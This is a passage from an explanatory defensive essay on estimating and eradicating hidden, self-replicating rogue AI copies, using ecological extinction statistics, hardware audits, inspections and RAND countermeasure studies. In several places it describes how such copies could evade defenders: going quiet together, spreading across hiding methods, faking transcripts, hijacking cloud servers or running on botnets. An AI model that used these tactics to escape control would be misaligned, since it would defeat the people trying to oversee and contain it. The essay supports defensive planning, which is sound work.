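In the extinction formula, each extra copy makes survival a little more likely. But if copies need one another's help to multiply, survival depends on whether there are enough of them for the population to grow. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

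In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the full growth equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ].

Here τ is the duration of one joint attempt to add copies, p(N) is its chance of success, κ is the number of new copies per existing copy after a success, and μ is the share of copies lost during an attempt. Additions and losses balance at the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β),

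where, as before, N_ref copies succeed with probability p_ref and β describes how much extra copies help.

The equation assumes that a success adds copies in proportion to the number already there, which requires that computing power and other resources don't run short. It also assumes that each copy faces the same risk of loss whatever the population size, and that the amount of useful work grows in proportion to N, as it would if copies divided up a search and shared what they found.

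Suppose the threshold is 500 copies, the estimate is 100 and the true number is 1,000. Assume also that p_ref stays at 10% for 16 copies, a success adds one copy per existing copy, a fifth of the copies disappear during each one-day attempt, and β is 0.0342. Defenders who believe the estimate will expect the population to shrink by 4.5% a day at first and to halve in about 13 days. The real population will on average grow by 1.9% a day at first and double in about 26 days.

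With a threshold, the size of the error matters less than whether the estimate falls on the same side of the threshold as the true count. Suppose the true count is 1,000 and the threshold is between 400 and 600. An estimate of 400 would lead to the same wrong forecast as an estimate of 100, while an estimate of 600 would be 40% too low but still predict the right direction. Copies that hide by doing nothing don't count towards the threshold.

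Crawley and Tanaka call their model a "toy theory" and say it isn't meant for precise predictions. Nobody has observed such a threshold in a population of AI agents. They fitted β to published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws, which gave values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much the model reasoned. Each fit used only three points (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test had nothing to do with adding copies. With those values, the threshold in their main example changes from 463 to anywhere from about 88 to about 1,780, a twentyfold range that is wider than the tenfold error in the count.

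The threshold also depends on how well large groups work together. In the same example, it rises from 463 to 550 if a bottleneck limits the group's total work, and to 1,714 if copies duplicate some of each other's work. If crowding eventually makes extra copies a hindrance, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow.

Another weakness of the equation is that it follows the average over many possible outcomes. With the figures above, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. If 22 of the next 100 attempts succeed, which is the expected share at 1,000 copies, the population falls from 1,000 to about 11. A few lucky runs with many early successes keep the average rising while most populations above the threshold shrink. Because all the copies share the result of each attempt, even defenders with the right count and the right threshold could make the wrong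 forecast. This problem would be much smaller if each attempt added or removed only a small percentage of the population.

### When one discovery removes every copy

The extinction formula assumes that each copy's line survives or dies out independently of the others. Tanaka and Wahl describe this as a common simplification in rescue models, but it is doubtful for AI copies that use the same hiding method, because defenders who discover that method may find every copy at once.

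Let c be the probability that such a discovery removes the whole population. Then

probability of extinction = c + (1 − c) × (1 − s)^N.

With c = 0.2 and s = 0.001, the probability of extinction is 0.92 for 100 copies, 0.49 for 1,000 and 0.20 for 10,000. The simple formula gave 0.00005 for 10,000 copies, which is 4,000 times too low. The probability can't fall below 0.2, however many copies there are. In the extreme case, where each copy has a 0.001 chance of surviving but they all survive or die together, the probability of extinction is 0.999 at any population size, so a wrong count makes no difference.

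If the copies are divided among several hiding methods, the chance of extinction depends more on the number of methods than on the number of copies. Suppose 1,000 copies use five methods, and each method independently has a 30% chance of staying undiscovered. The probability that defenders discover all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and it would be the same for 10,000 copies. Defenders would therefore learn more by counting methods, although undiscovered methods are as hard to count as hidden copies.

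Lo and Zhao's model shows how a population can benefit from varied behaviour. In each generation, conditions favour one of two actions, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 90% of the time, a line that always chooses it has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations. A large line grows fastest in the long run if 90% of its members choose the first action and 10% the second, so that some always survive. The drawback of this mix is that each successful individual must leave about 1.4 offspring on average to keep the line from shrinking.

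Identical copies tend to make the same choices, so they might find it hard to divide themselves up like this. Shared loss therefore gives some grounds for optimism about extinction. Defenders can estimate s by watching many copies, but c is hard to estimate because a discovery that removes the whole population can happen only once.

### Does silence mean extinction?

After a campaign, defenders would probably judge whether it had worked by how long they had gone without seeing a copy. Biologists face the same problem with rare species, and in 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test based on the dates of sightings. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, give its simplest form:

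p = (tₙ / T)ⁿ,

where n is the number of sightings, T is the length of the observation period and tₙ is the time of the last sighting.

The test assumes that the species still exists and that people see it at a constant average rate. Each sighting is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, and p is the chance that all n would fall before tₙ. If defenders watch for 100 days and see ten copies, the last on day 50, then p = (50/100)¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is strong evidence of extinction by the usual standards.

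However, a low p-value is evidence against the whole assumption, including the constant rate. If the copies were all still running on day 50 and went quiet together, the record and the p-value would be the same as if they had gone extinct. A partial drop in visibility could also produce a long gap. Ten sightings in 50 days is one every five days. If the copies became a tenth as visible, defenders would expect one sighting in the next 50 days and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. To be 95% sure of at least one sighting at the new rate, they would have to watch for 150 days.

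Solow also devised a version of the test for declining species, which people see less and less often. Smith and Solow applied both versions to the Caribbean monk seal, last seen in 1952. The constant-rate test gave a p-value of 0.022, but the declining-rate test gave 0.17, so almost 60 years without a sighting was not conclusive. They point out that the earlier sightings show no sign of a decline, which makes the second test questionable here. If the ten AI sightings had come at regular five-day intervals, the declining-rate test would raise p from 0.001 to about 0.04. The declining-rate test still assumes a smooth decline, so it wouldn't allow for copies that all went quiet on the same day.

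The sightings must also be independent. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, say that several sightings at the same place on the same date could count as one. If a single mistake exposed all ten copies, n would be 1 and p would be 0.5, which is no evidence of extinction. They also warn that in eradication campaigns a sighting is often a removal, so the sightings help cause the decline. They say that nobody can check a method's assumptions from the sightings alone, and that analysts should choose a method based on how people collected the record.

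A failed search can wrongly suggest extinction even when the target isn't reacting to the search. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody had recorded since 1997. Researchers searched for it thoroughly in 2005 and 2006 without finding it, but it turned up in 2014.

The p-value of 0.001 is also not the probability that copies remain. To get that probability, defenders have to combine the sightings with how likely survival seemed beforehand, and a wrong count can affect this step. McCrea and colleagues describe a Bayesian version of Solow's test that combines the two. Assuming extinction was equally likely at any time in the 100 days, the record of ten sightings is about 57 times as likely if the copies are extinct as if they are still running at a constant visibility.

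The table starts from this section's opening forecasts of a 90% chance of extinction for 100 copies and 37% for 1,000. The last column shows the results if surviving copies had a 50% chance of going completely quiet, at a time as unpredictable as that of extinction.

| Population size assumed | Chance that copies remain, if they never go quiet | Chance that copies remain, if they might go quiet |
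|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 47% |

Defenders who undercount the copies and ignore the possibility that the copies went quiet will put the chance of survivors at 0.2% when it is close to 50%. Correcting only the count would raise their estimate to 3%, and correcting only for the possibility of quiet copies would raise it to 5%.

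## What can still be known about a population that hides?

Because coordinated copies can distort every kind of estimate described so far, defenders would do better to report a range than a single number. Each end of the range should be based on something the copies can't easily fake.

### The lowest and highest possible numbers

The lower end is the number of distinct copies that searchers have confirmed. In the shy case, the two sweeps found 360 different copies, so N was at least 360 if all of them were still running. In the hiding case, the confirmed minimum is 96. Chao's lower bound can give a higher figure, but it assumes that copies don't become harder to find after being found. For a confirmed minimum, searchers only have to be sure that the copies were different and were running at the same time. The minimum becomes uninformative late in a campaign, because it falls to zero once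 defenders have removed every copy they know about.

The upper bound on N comes from a resource the copies need, most obviously computing hardware. Suppose auditors can account for all of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for running AI models) except 10,000, and the copies can run only on those. At 8 accelerators per server, that is 1,250 servers. If each server runs one copy, N can't exceed 1,250. But several copies can share a server, because one loaded set of weights can serve many agents at once. At 50 copies per server, the upper bound is 62,500. The total computing power is the same in both cases, so defenders can put a tighter upper bound on how much work the population could do than on N.

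Whether a range from 360 to 62,500 copies is useful depends on the decision. If each sweep removes half of the remaining copies, reducing the expected number of survivors to 0.01 takes 16 sweeps starting from 360 copies and 23 starting from 62,500, so defenders could plan for 23. But the range is too wide to forecast extinction. If each copy has a 0.001 chance of leaving a surviving line, the probability of extinction is 70% for 360 copies and practically zero for 62,500.

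### How much hardware is missing?

Nobody could set the ceiling as low as 10,000 accelerators today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. At the same rates as before, a million chips could run between 125,000 and 6.25 million copies.

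Even the figure of a million is shaky, because it is what remains after a large subtraction. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group estimates total sales mainly from chip makers' revenue, allocates shares to the big buyers, and puts the rest under "Other". If the 15.7 million were 5% too high, another 785,000 chips would be missing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reported a mistake of about this size in April 2026. The group had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

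Estimates of chip smuggling show how wide the range can be when people hide hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower end is close to the nearly 300,000 documented in indictments and investigative reporting, while the upper end allows for undetected smuggling. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had much less evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and warned that these data were probably unreliable.

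Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why small ones are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

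*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Tracking should work better for new chips than for those already sold. Any audit would need frequent updates. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If the share of capacity missing from the audit stayed constant, the missing amount would grow at about the same rate.

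### Copies on hardware that isn't missing

The ceiling holds only if the copies can't run anywhere else, and at present they probably could. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, so it attributes rented computing power to the cloud company. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the tracked total at the end of 2025. A copy that rented or hijacked a server from one of them would be using a chip with a known owner. Auditors should therefore treat a chip as accounted for only if someone has checked what it is running.

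Consumer hardware is another gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors out of their analysis. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies without a single accelerator. Defenders could add a separate ceiling for each type of hardware, but if any one ceiling were loose, the total would be loose too. Here, 62,500 copies on missing servers plus 133,000 on household devices would make 195,500.

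The ceiling would also rise if smaller models became capable enough to act as copies, because more would fit on each server. The ceiling excludes stored weights that could be run later.

### Counting only the copies that can be found

Defenders can also choose a more modest quantity to estimate. Johndrow and colleagues replace N with N_α, the number of individuals whose probability of appearing on at least one list is above a threshold, α. They show that an estimate of N_α has a limited error even when the error for N has no limit:

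expected squared error ≤ N_α × (1/α − 1).

If 1,000 copies are above a threshold of 0.1, the right-hand side is 9,000, so the typical error is at most about 95 copies. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises this limit to about 315, and the limit grows without bound as the threshold approaches zero. These figures are a best case, because the formula assumes that searchers know the probability for every individual they found, which in practice they have to estimate from the lists.

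Johndrow and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 2,000 with four lists. Their method's typical error was 124 for the population above a threshold of 0.1, compared with 797 for the whole population. They also tried three conventional models on three kinds of population. In six of the nine combinations, the 95% interval for the total almost never contained the true number. For real records of 68 snowshoe hares, earlier models had given totals from 76 to 92, and one interval reached 153. The researchers' estimates of the observable population were around 80 at every threshold they tried.

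In the hiding case, defenders would report about 100 copies with more than a 10% chance of being found, and an unknown number with less. That statement is true, unlike the claim that N is 100. But the method doesn't help in the shy case, where every copy had a 36% chance of appearing on at least one list, so all 1,000 were above the threshold. The method assumes that being found doesn't change a copy's visibility, so it would overcount the copies, as the Lincoln–Petersen formula did.

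A fall in N_α is also ambiguous. If half of the visible copies go quiet, N_α halves even though defenders have removed nothing.

### How much hiding would change a decision?

Defenders can also keep the estimate and calculate how wrong its main assumption would have to be before they changed their minds. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy built one into their method for several lists, so an analyst can see how departures from the assumption about dependence would change the total.

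A simple version for AI copies uses the share of the population that is completely hidden, h:

N = visible copies / (1 − h).

Suppose a count gives 100 visible copies. The table shows how large the hidden share would have to be to overturn three conclusions. The threshold of 463 comes from Crawley and Tanaka's example. The second row assumes that hidden copies still collaborate, and the third assumes that each copy has a 0.001 chance of leaving a surviving line.

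| Conclusion drawn from 100 visible copies | Hidden share that overturns it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 copies are running | 50% |
| There are too few copies to grow (fewer than 463) | 78% |
| Extinction is more likely than not | 86% |

The analysis doesn't show which share is realistic, and coordinated copies could choose it. Analysts face the same difficulty if they work with the dependence between two lists. In the hiding case, N would reach 200 if the odds of appearing on the second list were 26 times as high for copies on the first list as for copies missing from it. A biologist might reasonably dismiss a ratio of 26 for fish, but the true ratio in the hiding case was 226.

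Defenders can use the hardware ceiling to calculate the largest share of copies that could be hidden. If the hardware could run at most 1,250 copies, up to 92% could be hidden, and all three conclusions would remain in doubt. If it could run only 400, at most 75% could be hidden, so the second and third conclusions would be safe and only the first would remain in doubt.

### Evidence that the copies can't shape

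Better evidence would narrow the range of estimates more than better formulas would. The most useful records are those kept by someone other than the copies, or those whose accuracy the copies depend on.

Seized operator records can be excellent, as researchers found when they took over the server that Torpig's bots reported to. A rogue population may have no operator, but one copy might keep a list of the others to divide up work. Defenders could trust such a list if the copies depended on it and hadn't expected anyone else to read it. They should still check a sample of entries for invented copies, and look for omissions by checking whether copies found by some other route are on the list. If random inspections had found 50 copies and 45 were on the list, the list would be about 90% complete, with a 95% interval from roughly 78% to 97%.

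Logs kept by cloud companies and internet providers are trustworthy if the copies can't alter them or freely choose what gets recorded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could put faked commands and results in their transcripts, so those transcripts failed the first condition. A provider's traffic log might be accurate and out of the copies' reach, but they could still change what it records by sending less traffic. Electricity use is harder to manipulate because a copy needs power to run. Koopmanschap and Barten list power and network measurements taken outside the chip among the ways to monitor a data centre.

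Comparing independent records can expose a false one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. Satellite images provide a similar check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that activity at data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis didn't always match what companies had announced.

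Unannounced random inspections can also narrow the range. Suppose a cloud company has 1,250 servers and inspectors examine 125 of them at random. If they find no copies, and an inspection never misses one, they can be 95% confident that no more than 28 of the company's servers are running copies. That limit equals 28 copies if each affected server runs one, or 1,400 if each runs fifty. If inspectors miss the copies on half of the affected servers they examine, the limit rises to just under 60 servers.

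For this to work, inspectors have to choose the servers using a system the copies can't read, and examine them before the copies can leave or shut down. Even a day's notice would be too much, since a replication in Palisade's tests took an hour or less. Inspectors also need a complete list of servers to draw from, or the ceiling for missing hardware would have to be added to the one for inspected hardware. With 1,400 possible copies on listed servers and 62,500 on missing ones, defenders would gain far more from finding the missing servers than from inspecting more of the listed ones.

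Inspectors can sample paperwork in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests spot checks on samples of chip sales data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds whistleblower programmes, which could work even for small groups of computers. Whistleblowers would help most where people knowingly hosted copies, because the staff of a company whose servers had been hijacked might not know there was anything to report.

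### What arms control had that defenders would lack

Governments have managed to count one another's weapons despite good reasons to mislead, partly because they agreed to limit concealment. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites, or use deliberate concealment to impede them. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, also required each side to declare its numbers regularly. It gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

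These rules dealt with two problems that ruin counts of hidden populations. The identifiers let inspectors recognise a missile they had seen before, and the ban on deliberate concealment limited how far a government could make its weapons harder to see in response to the count. Neither government had to reveal everything. Russia, for example, could declare how many missiles its submarines carried without saying where the submarines were on patrol.

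No such rule would bind rogue copies. Each government accepted the limits so that the other would too, and each had territory, officials and a reputation at stake. Copies in hiding have made no promise, and defenders have offered them nothing in return. The arrangement was fragile even between governments. New START inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A rogue population that wanted to negotiate could prove a minimum size by passing Douceur's simultaneous test, but it would have no comparable way to prove a maximum.

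Treaties could still help by binding the people who own the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special monitoring hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods, with historical precedents and ways to evade each one. Methods like these could lower the limit that hardware places on the number of copies, without the copies' cooperation.

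### Countermeasures that don't need a count

Some responses work the same way however many copies there are. Slowing the copies' growth is one, provided they don't need one another's help to multiply. If defenders fixed the security flaws that copies were exploiting and halved growth from 10% to 5% between sweeps, they would need to remove just under 5% of the copies in each sweep, instead of 9%, to stop the population growing. Defenders can also cut the power to a data centre without knowing how many copies it holds, though they need to know that some are there.

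In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers much more drastic measures. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The number of weapons needed depends on the area to cover. If each pulse were strong enough across 100,000 square kilometres, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons, whether there were 100 copies or 100,000. But Vermeer doubts this is viable. Buildings would shield many computers, damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI, and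 other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet wouldn't require a count either. One method would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. However, Vermeer points out that a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the copies, and people would then have to coordinate removing them without the internet. A shutdown could make it harder for the copies to coordinate their hiding by stopping them from warning one another, but it would also prevent defenders from searching remotely.

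Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. One type would spread through computers and use up the resources that rogue copies need. Another, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies and delete them. It could start without an estimate of N because it would deal with one machine at a time, but, like a sweep, it would miss any copy it couldn't recognise. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But a tool strong enough to win might be too independent for people to control.

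Defenders would still need to know roughly how serious the threat was before using any of these measures. A few hundred copies on household devices would hardly justify shutting down the internet. Defenders would also need to know who or what was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was a key need in shaping the international response.

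Deciding when to stop is the harder problem. After an internet shutdown, for example, defenders would need good evidence that N was zero or close to it before they could safely reconnect. If they missed one copy and the population grew from it by 10% a day, there would be 1,000 copies again after about 72 days.
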